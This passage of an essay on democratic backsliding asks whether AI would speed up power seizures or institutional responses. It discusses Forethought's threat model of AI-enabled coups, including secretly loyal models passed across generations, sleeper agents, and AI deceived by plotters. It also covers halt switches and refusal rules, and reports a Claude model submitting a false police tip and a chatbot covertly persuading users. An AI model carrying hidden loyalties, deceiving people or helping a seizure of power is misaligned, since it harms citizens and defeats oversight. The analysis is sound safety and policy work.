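The recoveries may not last either. *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), an article from the news site Vox, compares the U-turn study with a second one that seems to contradict it. The second study looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and nearly 90% of them failed to keep their recovered level of democracy for five years. Both findings can be true, because the first study measures success when the recovery ends and the second checks again later. Zambia, one of the best-known U-turns, restored democracy after its 2021 election, but by 2025 V-Dem again classified it as an autocracy.

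#### Does it help to act early?

On average, countries that reversed a democratic decline did so about five years after it began, or roughly one electoral term. According to V-Dem's brief, acting early is critical, and with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that had broken down returned to its previous level if the decline had lasted more than ten years.

The pattern fits cases in which a leader uses each term to make the next election harder to lose, but it does not prove that acting early causes success. Weak or unpopular leaders tend to fall early whatever their opponents do, as Bolsonaro did, so the early recoveries may be the easier ones. The five-year limit also leaves out countries that recovered after a long period of stable autocracy.

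Hungary will test the ten-year rule. Its decline lasted about 16 years by V-Dem's dates, and Magyar defeated Orbán more than a year after the brief appeared. Voters could still remove Orbán after a long takeover, but Hungary is not yet an exception to the rule because its scores are still far below their 2009 level.

### When elections fail as a check

An election can fail even if officials count every vote honestly. The most reliable way for a government to bring this about is to change the rules beforehand so that the opposition needs more votes to win. Capturing the media makes those votes harder to get. In late 2018 Orbán's allies handed more than 400 Hungarian news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. During the 2022 campaign, public television gave the main opposition candidate five minutes of airtime. The *Democracy Report* finds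 that government censorship of the media is growing in 32 of the 44 countries where democracy is now declining, which makes it the most widespread tactic.

A government can also postpone the election. In 1982 Sri Lanka's ruling party, which held more than four-fifths of parliament, was about to face its first parliamentary election under proportional representation. It instead called a referendum on extending parliament's term by six years. About 55% of voters agreed, and members elected in 1977 kept their seats until 1989. A fixed election date protects voters only if the parliamentary majority cannot change the date, either alone or through a single referendum held when it suits the majority.

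Winning an election may not be enough if the loser's appointees stay in office. Venezuela's opposition won 112 of 167 seats in December 2015, just enough for the two-thirds majority that parliament's strongest powers required. Seventeen days later, the outgoing parliament appointed 13 judges to the Supreme Court. Before the new members took their seats, the court suspended three of them, which left the opposition short of two-thirds. It later annulled most of the laws the new parliament passed. Freezing senior appointments between an election and the handover would prevent such late appointments, but the rule would have to be in force, with independent judges to apply it, before the government expects to lose.

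## Whether AI would make power seizures faster

When a seizure failed, it was usually because people did not cooperate. Peru's police chief asked President Castillo for legal grounds, Guatemala's army split, and senior officials in Berlin ignored Kapp. Paperwork rarely caused long delays. Whether AI would speed up a seizure therefore depends less on how quickly it can plan or write than on whether a leader would still need people who can refuse.

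### The argument for AI-enabled coups

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group take over a country: AI workers loyal to one person, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

AI workers could become loyal to one person without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. They are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not trained on which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow a robot army programmed just to follow the president, although he thinks the Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control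 over the military.

Hidden loyalties would matter most to someone with no legal right to command an army, such as the head of an AI company. That person could tell the AI systems that develop the company's next model to make it secretly loyal. The new model would do the same to its successor, and a later generation might run weapons or government offices. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

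Exclusive access means a few officials or executives have systems far better than anyone else's at tasks such as political strategy or hacking. Davidson is less sure that this would be enough by itself. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of such a system would be to ask it how to get loyal AI into the army and the ministries.

Only part of this argument is about speed. Forethought makes three claims that are:

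- **Thinking.** An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, does 30 days of human thinking in a day. At a hundred times human speed it does 300.
- **Weapons.** Raising an army is slow and visible today. A single AI project might do more thinking about military technology in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years, and then build a force in secret.
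- **AI progress.** Once AI can do AI research, several dangerous abilities could arrive at about the same time, which would leave little time to prepare safeguards.

All three claims mostly concern the time before the first public act. They imply that institutions would get less warning and would face an opponent who had already finished most of the work. They imply much less about how long the public part would last. The paper's central claim is that a coup might need the cooperation of only a handful of people, where it now needs that of many.

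Davidson expects even a president with a loyal robot army to take over gradually rather than in one night. He told AXRP that such a president would probably show no more force than necessary, because it helps to look legitimate. The president would ignore one check after another, send the robots to clear away protesters, and replace officials who objected. This could presumably take months, but nobody could stop the later steps.

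Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson on slower routes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a United States where elections continue, but AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. In that scenario, it would be hard even to say when to start measuring the response time.

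### Which stages AI could shorten

A seizure involves several kinds of work, and AI would not speed them all up equally.

| Stage | What took the time in past cases | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unknown, because it was mostly secret | Probably, and fewer people would need to know |
| Winning supporters | Bargaining with generals, parties and members of parliament | Greatly, if the leader no longer needed them |
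| Drafting decrees | Often only hours | Yes, but this saves little |
| Identifying opponents | Years of collecting files | Yes, perhaps greatly |
| Enforcing | Hours or days, depending on who obeyed | Only with obedient AI that can use force |
| Gaining acceptance | Months or years | Uncertain |

AI's main benefit to someone planning a power seizure may be secrecy. In 1993, the leaders of Russia's parliament learned of Yeltsin's plan at least four days before he acted. A president who consulted only an AI would be less likely to give opponents that warning. But good strategic advice may be one of the later skills AI acquires. Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that he expected it to come after coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. A political plan has to be tried in a complicated society before anyone knows whether it worked.

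Drafting was already quick without AI. Germany's Reichstag Fire Decree, for example, took less than a day. Faster drafting would matter more in a gradual takeover, which needs many laws that fit together. Forethought expects AI to help leaders find loopholes in constitutional safeguards. But parliament would still have to pass the laws needed for a gradual takeover.

Among the uses of AI that don't replace soldiers, identifying opponents could save the most time. Turkey's officials had been collecting files for years before the purge, and they scored officers with a spreadsheet. AI could read letters, messages and personnel records that a spreadsheet cannot handle, so a leader who started only after a crisis might still have a list within days. The list might be full of mistakes, but mistakes did not stop Turkey's purge. Forethought adds that governments often lack the staff to use all their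 legal powers. Cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and bring more cases against selected opponents while staying largely within the law.

### What happens when nobody hesitates

Soldiers and officials who hesitate to carry out a leader's orders help the defenders of a constitution by delaying those orders and by remaining free to carry out someone else's. When Guatemala's army abandoned Serrano, for example, it also enforced the court's decision against him.

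Both effects change the margin, N − C. People who stall delay the point of no return (N), and people who change sides bring compliance (C) forward. If obedient AI replaced them, N would come earlier and C might never come. A parliament might then gain nothing by halving the time it needs to vote.

The events in Seoul give a rough idea of how much the first effect could matter. Soldiers were inside the National Assembly building for half an hour before members voted to end martial law. If machines that followed orders exactly had replaced the hesitant troops, the point of no return might have come within that half hour, and a response that took two and a half hours would have been too slow.

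A leader might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough if a tenth of the AI systems were secretly loyal and the other nine-tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Military robots that do nothing help whoever moves first, even though inaction sounds safe. But a tenth would be enough only if nobody else acted. If most of the army were still human, officers could respond to a vote in parliament or a crowd in the street, as they have in the past.

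A new ruler would also depend less on the rest of society. Davidson gives the example of a coup in Ghana, after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers needed other people to keep the country running. He argues that with sufficiently capable AI, they might have been able to replace those people.

One objection is that many seizures already take only hours. Bukele's party replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges in one evening, and Turkey suspended thousands of judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt. Both acted without AI, so a lack of speed is unlikely to have held them back.

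This is right about those cases, but they were quick because the police obeyed. AI could give the same obedience to leaders like Serrano and Yoon, who lacked it. If so, it would mainly affect how many seizures succeed, and their durations might barely change. Nearly half of recorded coup attempts have failed, so the success rate could rise substantially.

### A limit on the time saved

Suppose that AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total. If a share p of the original time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

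(1 − p) + p/s

The first term is the time taken by work that AI has not sped up, and the second is the time taken by work that it has. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the total cannot fall below 1 − p.

The next table applies the formula to a seizure of 52 days, the time from Hitler's appointment to the Enabling Act. The shares are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

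| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 days | 37 days | 36 days |
| 60% | 24 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 6 days | 5 days |

If AI can do only 30% of the work, making it another ten times better at that part saves little time, while increasing the share it can do saves much more.

In Germany, AI could probably have shortened only a small share of the 52 days between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and the Enabling Act. Fifty of those days had passed before the new Reichstag met, and much of that time went on an election campaign and the wait for parliament to open. Drafting the Act faster would not have brought the election forward.

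But Hitler held the election because he wanted a majority, and he wanted the Enabling Act partly because judges and officials cared about legality. The formula assumes that a leader does the same work as before, only faster. A leader with obedient AI might skip some of it. If q is the share of the time that goes on steps the leader can now leave out, the formula becomes

(1 − p − q) + p/s

Suppose that AI makes 20% of the work ten times faster. If the leader still has to complete every step, 52 days become about 43. If the leader can also skip the 60% of the work spent on winning votes and consent, the 52 days become about 11. These shares are invented too, but they show why a modest speed-up of the paperwork matters less than no longer needing anyone's agreement.

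Both versions assume that the tasks happen one after another. But in 1933 Göring was purging the police while the parties campaigned, so a faster purge alone might not have shortened the seizure of power.

### Can AI win people over quickly?

If leaders still need supporters, AI might help them persuade people. The best evidence comes from two sets of experiments in 2026, whose results seem at first to conflict.

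Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

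AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that once raised money for the charity raised them by less than 7 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims seemed to be about as persuasive as true ones.

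Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading would hurt a leader who needs lasting support more than one holding a referendum next week.

The second study tested what happens when people use a chatbot as they normally would. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) designed a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered American voters for eight weeks. Some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and, after the eight weeks, had one openly persuasive conversation.

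| Treatment | Change on the opinion scale, in standard deviations | Change in support for a monthly payment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The difficulty was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's version, but 40% of that group still never saw basic income mentioned.

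The two studies are therefore consistent. AI persuades well once people agree to discuss a subject, but a chatbot cannot easily get them to discuss it without being detected. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

A power seizure might be an exception. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have firm opinions about it, and few people mention it unprompted. On the night a president closes parliament, many people would ask their chatbot what was happening. Since users would be raising the subject themselves, the effect might be closer to 21 points than to one. But many of them would already hold strong views, which could make them harder to persuade.

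Neither study measures what officers expect other officers to do, which is what matters most to them during a coup. Forethought imagines an army in which almost everyone relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters make it tell every user that the army already supports the coup. An officer could believe this without changing any political opinion. Persuading officers in this way might take minutes, but the plotters would need to control a system that the army trusted.

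### What AI can do in late 2026

Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyberattacks. It also assumes that AI can do physical work, including that of soldiers. AI systems in late 2026 meet parts of this description.

They come closest in persuasion, at least in short text conversations with willing participants. 80,000 Hours notes that abilities like this may have a low ceiling, which would make AI less transformative than the argument supposes. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, none of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders was reliably above the AI's, so any ceiling is higher than what skilled people reach in the same setting.

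Anthropic's model Claude Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself. In 2026 the company considered it too dangerous for general release and first gave it to selected organisations, including Apple and Google, so that they could repair their own systems. This was a mild form of exclusive access, since a private company decided who could use the model but chose many organisations with different interests rather than one small group.

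AI is much further from supplying the physical force that the argument requires. No country is known to have replaced its soldiers with AI that could seize power without them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would also have to become far more capable before they could do everything a soldier does.

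By contrast, Forethought says that military AI in 2025 was already normally designed to follow instructions, with its human operators responsible for keeping within the law. This is fairly safe while every system needs an operator who can refuse orders, but it becomes dangerous if armies keep the same design for systems that no longer need operators.

For now, AI could speed up planning, drafting and the search for opponents, and could help a leader campaign, but the leader would still depend on people to enforce orders.

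### Would armies adopt AI slowly?

Military procurement is often slow because existing suppliers do not want to lose their contracts and officers distrust technology they do not understand. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this objection in the 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, who agreed that it can be very slow. But competition between countries can speed up procurement, as it did when the United States rushed to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could.

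Slow military adoption of AI worries Hadshar more than it reassures her. An army that has bought little AI has had little practice in checking it, and she fears that adoption will be "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast". She would be more comfortable with a steady pace, but she thinks careful deployment matters more. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, an army might have no independent system good enough to test it, however much time the army had.

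The atomic bomb is an imperfect comparison because a few bombs were enough to change a war, whereas replacing a large part of an army would take factories, maintenance and many robots. Hadshar replies that a coup has sometimes needed only a battalion, provided everyone else believed it had won. The total number of robots therefore matters less than where they are and whether the remaining soldiers would resist them.

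Another objection is that AI forces might be unreliable. A commentary in Just Security argues that complex AI is unpredictable and can be hacked, so an army that relied on it would be harder to govern than one made up of well-trained people. A cautious leader might not want to attempt a coup with such an army. Responding to a related point on AXRP, Davidson said that the leader only has to believe the systems are loyal. The coup could succeed, and the AI might remove the leader afterwards.

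That reply is about AI that hides its disloyalty, but AI could also break down. A missing flight clearance delayed Yoon's helicopters, and a new kind of army would probably have failures of its own. Failures in an untested system might therefore give parliament some extra time on the first night, though nobody could count on them.

Slow procurement also gives institutions more time, but only before a seizure begins. An army might take fifteen years to buy robots that follow the president's orders without question. If the president then used them to seize power one night, parliament would have no more time to vote that night than if the army had bought them all in one year.

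## Whether AI would make institutions respond faster

Courts and parliaments can use AI too, so if it saves a leader a few days, it may also save opponents some time. How much depends on which part of their response was slow. In Guatemala in 1993, the judges ruled within hours, but getting soldiers and officials to obey took most of the following week, and faster drafting would not have shortened that.

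### Noticing and convening

AI could help people spot a gradual takeover, but they don't need it to notice a self-coup that begins with a presidential broadcast. A program could read every bill on the day it is published and work out, for example, that a lower retirement age would force out hundreds of judges. It could not have found Turkey's lists, because they were secret.

False alarms would be a problem for a program that watches for takeovers. Laebens found 26 takeovers in democracies over about thirty years. If roughly 90 countries were democratic at any one time, a given democracy had about a 1% chance of a takeover starting in a given year. If a program caught 90% of takeovers and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary years, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 country-years, so about five alarms in six would be wrong. Somebody would have to check each one, and officials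 might soon stop doing so.

Even the companies that run AI systems can be slow to notice what their systems do. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic presumably had a record of what the model had done, and if so, the delay came mostly from the time it took for someone to look at it.

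AI can do even less to speed up convening. In Seoul it took 107 minutes to get enough members past the police and open the sitting, and software could not have got them over the fence. A rule that lets members vote remotely would save more time, and it doesn't require AI. But AI makes such a rule harder to operate safely, because clerks have to be sure that the face and voice on the screen belong to a member and are not AI fakes.

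### What courts and parliaments already do with AI

Courts have mostly used AI for reading, sorting and drafting. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a tool called MARIA in December 2024 to draft summaries and reports. The court had said that an earlier tool, Victor, could do a sorting task in five seconds that took staff 44 minutes. In England, a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed in September 2025 that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute he was deciding without a hearing.

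In the United States, House leaders announced the same month that up to 6,000 staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, with a plan to use AI to draft and amend laws. It forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

Measured savings are smaller. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 5% of an eight-hour day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence that the time saved made people more productive. Courts and parliaments do different work, but these results are a reason not to read too much into Victor's five seconds, since an appeal still has to wait for a judge after a program sorts it.

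Drafting with AI has also produced errors that courts had to correct. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or other false material. In letters that became public in October, Judge Julien Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Judge Henry Wingate said a law clerk had used another AI tool, Perplexity. Both drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

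Wingate's mistake is more relevant here because his ruling was a provisional order blocking a state law, the kind of order a court would use to freeze a power grab. He replaced it within days, and little harm followed. But during a seizure of power, an order that quotes words the law does not contain would give a president who wanted to ignore the court an excellent excuse.

### How much time a court could save

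The formula for the limit on time saved also applies to courts. Britain's 2019 case over the suspension of Parliament took 27 days. The table uses an invented breakdown of a 27-day case, not the actual one, and assumes that AI makes research and writing ten times faster.

| Work | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching and writing the arguments | 9 days | 0.9 days |
| Waiting for notice periods and a hearing date | 9 days | 9 days |
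| Hearings | 4 days | 4 days |
| Judges' discussion and vote | 2 days | 2 days |
| Writing the judgment | 3 days | 0.3 days |
| Total | 27 days | 16.2 days |

AI speeds up the work that takes 12 of the case's 27 days, or about 44%. Even if AI did that work instantly, the case would still take 15 days. If the judges' staff spent two more days checking the citations, it would take about 18. Cutting the wait for a hearing from nine days to three would save six days with or without AI.

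The fastest courts, such as Pakistan's in 2022, saved time by shortening the procedure. AI would save less time in a court that already does this, because there is little drafting left to speed up.

### Delays worth keeping

Some of the remaining delay protects nobody. If a case waits a week because the courtroom is busy, the court can move it up the list. But a notice period gives the other side time to prepare an answer, and a hearing lets the judges discover that they have misunderstood something. Courts can cut both to hours in an emergency, but skipping them altogether does harm. Russia's judges ruled in 1993 without hearing either side, and the dispute about their ruling went on for years.

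Delays also slow down the people seizing power, which is presumably why El Salvador's Assembly skipped them when it replaced the constitutional judges. Faster lawmaking helps a parliament's majority, whatever its aims, so it would have helped Viktor Orbán at least as much as his opponents.

AI could even remove the delay that a legal procedure creates while still following the procedure. Individual hearings would have delayed Turkey's mass dismissals of September 2016 by about three months, but AI could conduct all the hearings at once and finish in an hour. A right to a hearing would then protect officials only if the law required a person to conduct it.

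Votes are also worth keeping because soldiers would have little reason to obey an AI's prediction of how each member would vote, even though the AI could announce the result immediately. Members who vote in public take a personal risk, which may help persuade an officer that the resistance is serious.

### AI that refuses

The fastest response is one that takes effect without anyone having to meet. An expiry rule works this way, and developers can try to do something similar by training AI to refuse to help with an unlawful seizure, so that it refuses the first order, perhaps before the public knows about the plan. If AI does replace soldiers and officials, such refusals would make up for some of the lost human hesitation that has stopped seizures in the past.

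Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, its current rules for Claude, in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that one of the most catastrophic outcomes would be a global takeover by people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", using AI to seize power illegitimately. They want Claude to be able to refuse an order as a conscientious objector would, but not to use lies or sabotage to stop its legitimate overseers from pausing it. Such a refusal would deprive plotters of Claude's help, but they could still switch to another company's model.

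OpenAI has a similar document, the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". These red lines do not mention coups, though closing a parliament would presumably cross the last one. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. The new version adds that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the work, which matters if a leader can divide a task among thousands of AI agents.

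An AI that refuses unlawful orders first has to recognise them, and even constitutional judges disagree about what is lawful. Four of the thirteen judges in Moscow dissented in 1993. Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude often lacks context, cannot always verify what people tell it, and may be deliberately deceived. A plotter could tell a military AI that the members of parliament were staging a coup. Plotters could also convince the army's AI that the lawful government's orders were illegitimate, so that it did nothing while they took the palace.

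Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model also defaults to doing nothing when two of the highest-level principles conflict. This default is sensible for a chatbot but much less so for a military system during a coup.

Refusal would probably work best for a short list of acts that need little interpretation, such as entering a parliament by force or detaining its members during a vote. Drawing up that list in advance would give the defenders some of the advantage that people carrying out a purge get from a prepared list. The list would still not cover a gradual takeover like Hungary's.

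Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it, and an army would probably buy one of those. Training is also unreliable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully follow the rules, partly because a model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. This could happen in a coup, which would be a very new situation for a model.

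### Halting a system in 35 seconds

If an AI does not refuse, someone may still be able to switch it off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the AI jobs on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the wider safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of these safeguards stops a training job without waiting for a decision if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

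Thirty-five seconds is far less time than any army has taken to obey a court, but it is measured from the decision and so covers only the last stage of the response. The same switch at Anthropic in July 2026 would have saved no time in responding to the false police tip, because for two months nobody knew there was anything to stop. An automatic halt also removes the wait for a decision, but its designers have to define the trigger beforehand. They can easily define reaching the internet, but not abuse of a state of emergency.

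Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. A government could build its surveillance or detention systems the same way, so that they shut down on a fixed date unless parliament renews their authorisation. Enforcing the expiry date would then no longer depend on the police to stop. This design would be much riskier for air defence, because an enemy could disarm the country by destroying the control centre.

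### Who controls the rule or the switch

For now, the companies control both kinds of safeguard. OpenAI writes its Model Spec and sets limits on the instructions developers and users can give, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Anthropic makes final decisions on safety through its official decision-making processes. Claude would not be obliged to cooperate with a group inside the company that bypassed those processes, or with thieves who stole the model. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* objects that it is extremely unclear how Claude should behave in those cases.

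A commentary in Lawfare questions where a company gets the authority to issue a "constitution". Political constitutions limit rulers to protect the ruled, whereas Anthropic wrote Claude's primarily for Claude to read and can amend it without asking anyone outside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make amendment difficult, because the text is at best a second draft and will need correcting. That is reasonable while the main danger is a badly written rule. But easy amendment is a weakness if the person who controls the rules is the danger, because an executive planning to seize power could start by deleting the sentence that forbids it.

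A waiting period might address both concerns. The company could correct most of the text at any time, but a change to the rules on seizing power would take effect only after, say, 60 days' public notice. Outsiders would need a way to check that the model in use matched the published text.

A switch needs even more care than a rule, because whoever can halt a hostile army's AI can also halt a loyal army's. If one minister held the switch, a plotter would only need to win over or arrest that person. Requiring several people to agree makes misuse harder, but it brings back the delay of convening them.

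Forethought recommends that governments spread control of military AI by buying it from more than one provider and by letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. With three equal suppliers, a secret loyalty planted by one company would reach a third of the systems. Davidson thinks a tenth might be enough for a coup if the rest stood idle, so the other two suppliers' systems would have to be able to resist. If every contract requires obedience to the commander-in-chief, having several suppliers would help much less against a president who gives orders openly.

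A leader could also cancel such safeguards before using the AI. Forethought accepts this, but argues that one person could not remove some of them, such as terms of service that the supplier enforces technically. It adds that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

### Laws that would take years

Legislators could make these safeguards compulsory, but they have been slow. In December 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress has not passed a bill by the time its new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce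 it. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

Using AI to draft the bills would hardly change this, because the proposals are already written. They still need a majority, floor time and a president's signature.

Legislators may be right to move slowly on a law that affects a whole industry, and a hasty one could give the executive a new power over AI companies that a later president might abuse. But if they want safeguards in place before obedient AI arrives, they have to start several years ahead, when the danger still looks speculative to many of their voters.

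### If the executive has better AI

Suppose a seizure would reach the point of no return after 20 days and the response takes 15, leaving a margin of five days. If AI doubles the speed of both, the seizure takes 10 days and the response 7.5, so the margin shrinks to 2.5 days. If AI doubles the speed of the seizure but makes the response only 25% faster, the response takes 12 days and comes two days too late.

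In this example, institutions still respond in time only if the leader's gain in speed is less than a third larger than theirs. That margin is small, given how little of a court case AI can speed up.

The executive also usually has more money and more staff. In December 2025, three months after House leaders announced their 6,000 Copilot licences, the Pentagon opened an AI platform to about three million people. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Pentagon employs far more people than Congress, and both were getting commercial products of broadly similar quality. The inequality would be worse if the executive had systems that nobody else could use. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and that access to the best models could become very limited if AI grows more dangerous or the market less competitive.

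Better software would not fully close the gap, because the executive also holds the evidence. A court's AI cannot analyse an intelligence file that the government refuses to hand over.

Forethought proposes giving the legislature its own technical experts and sharing the most capable AI systems among several independent bodies. Defenders do not need to match the executive at everything. South Korea's Assembly needed 151 votes and a way to announce the result, and would have gained little from superhuman political strategy. Equal access to AI matters more in a gradual takeover, where somebody has to read hundreds of pages of draft law in time to object before the vote.

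### Does everyone gain from stopping a seizure?

The optimists' best argument is that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power. According to 80,000 Hours, that includes most of today's powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to a rival. A general, a billionaire or a party leader can't be sure of being the one person the AI obeys. Forethought makes the same point, and hopes that if powerful people agree on protections now, they can keep each other in check later.

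This is a good reason to expect support for safeguards, even from people who do not care about democracy. But a shared interest does not by itself produce a quick response. If Singh is right about coups, an army can let one succeed even though most of its officers oppose it. 80,000 Hours adds that people seeking power could hide what was happening, which would make it harder for others to act on their interests.

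Powerful people can also misjudge their own interests. The conservatives in Hitler's first cabinet, such as Papen and Hugenberg, had a lot to lose if he ruled alone. They helped him anyway because they expected to benefit from his government and keep their influence over it, but Hugenberg was out of the cabinet within five months.
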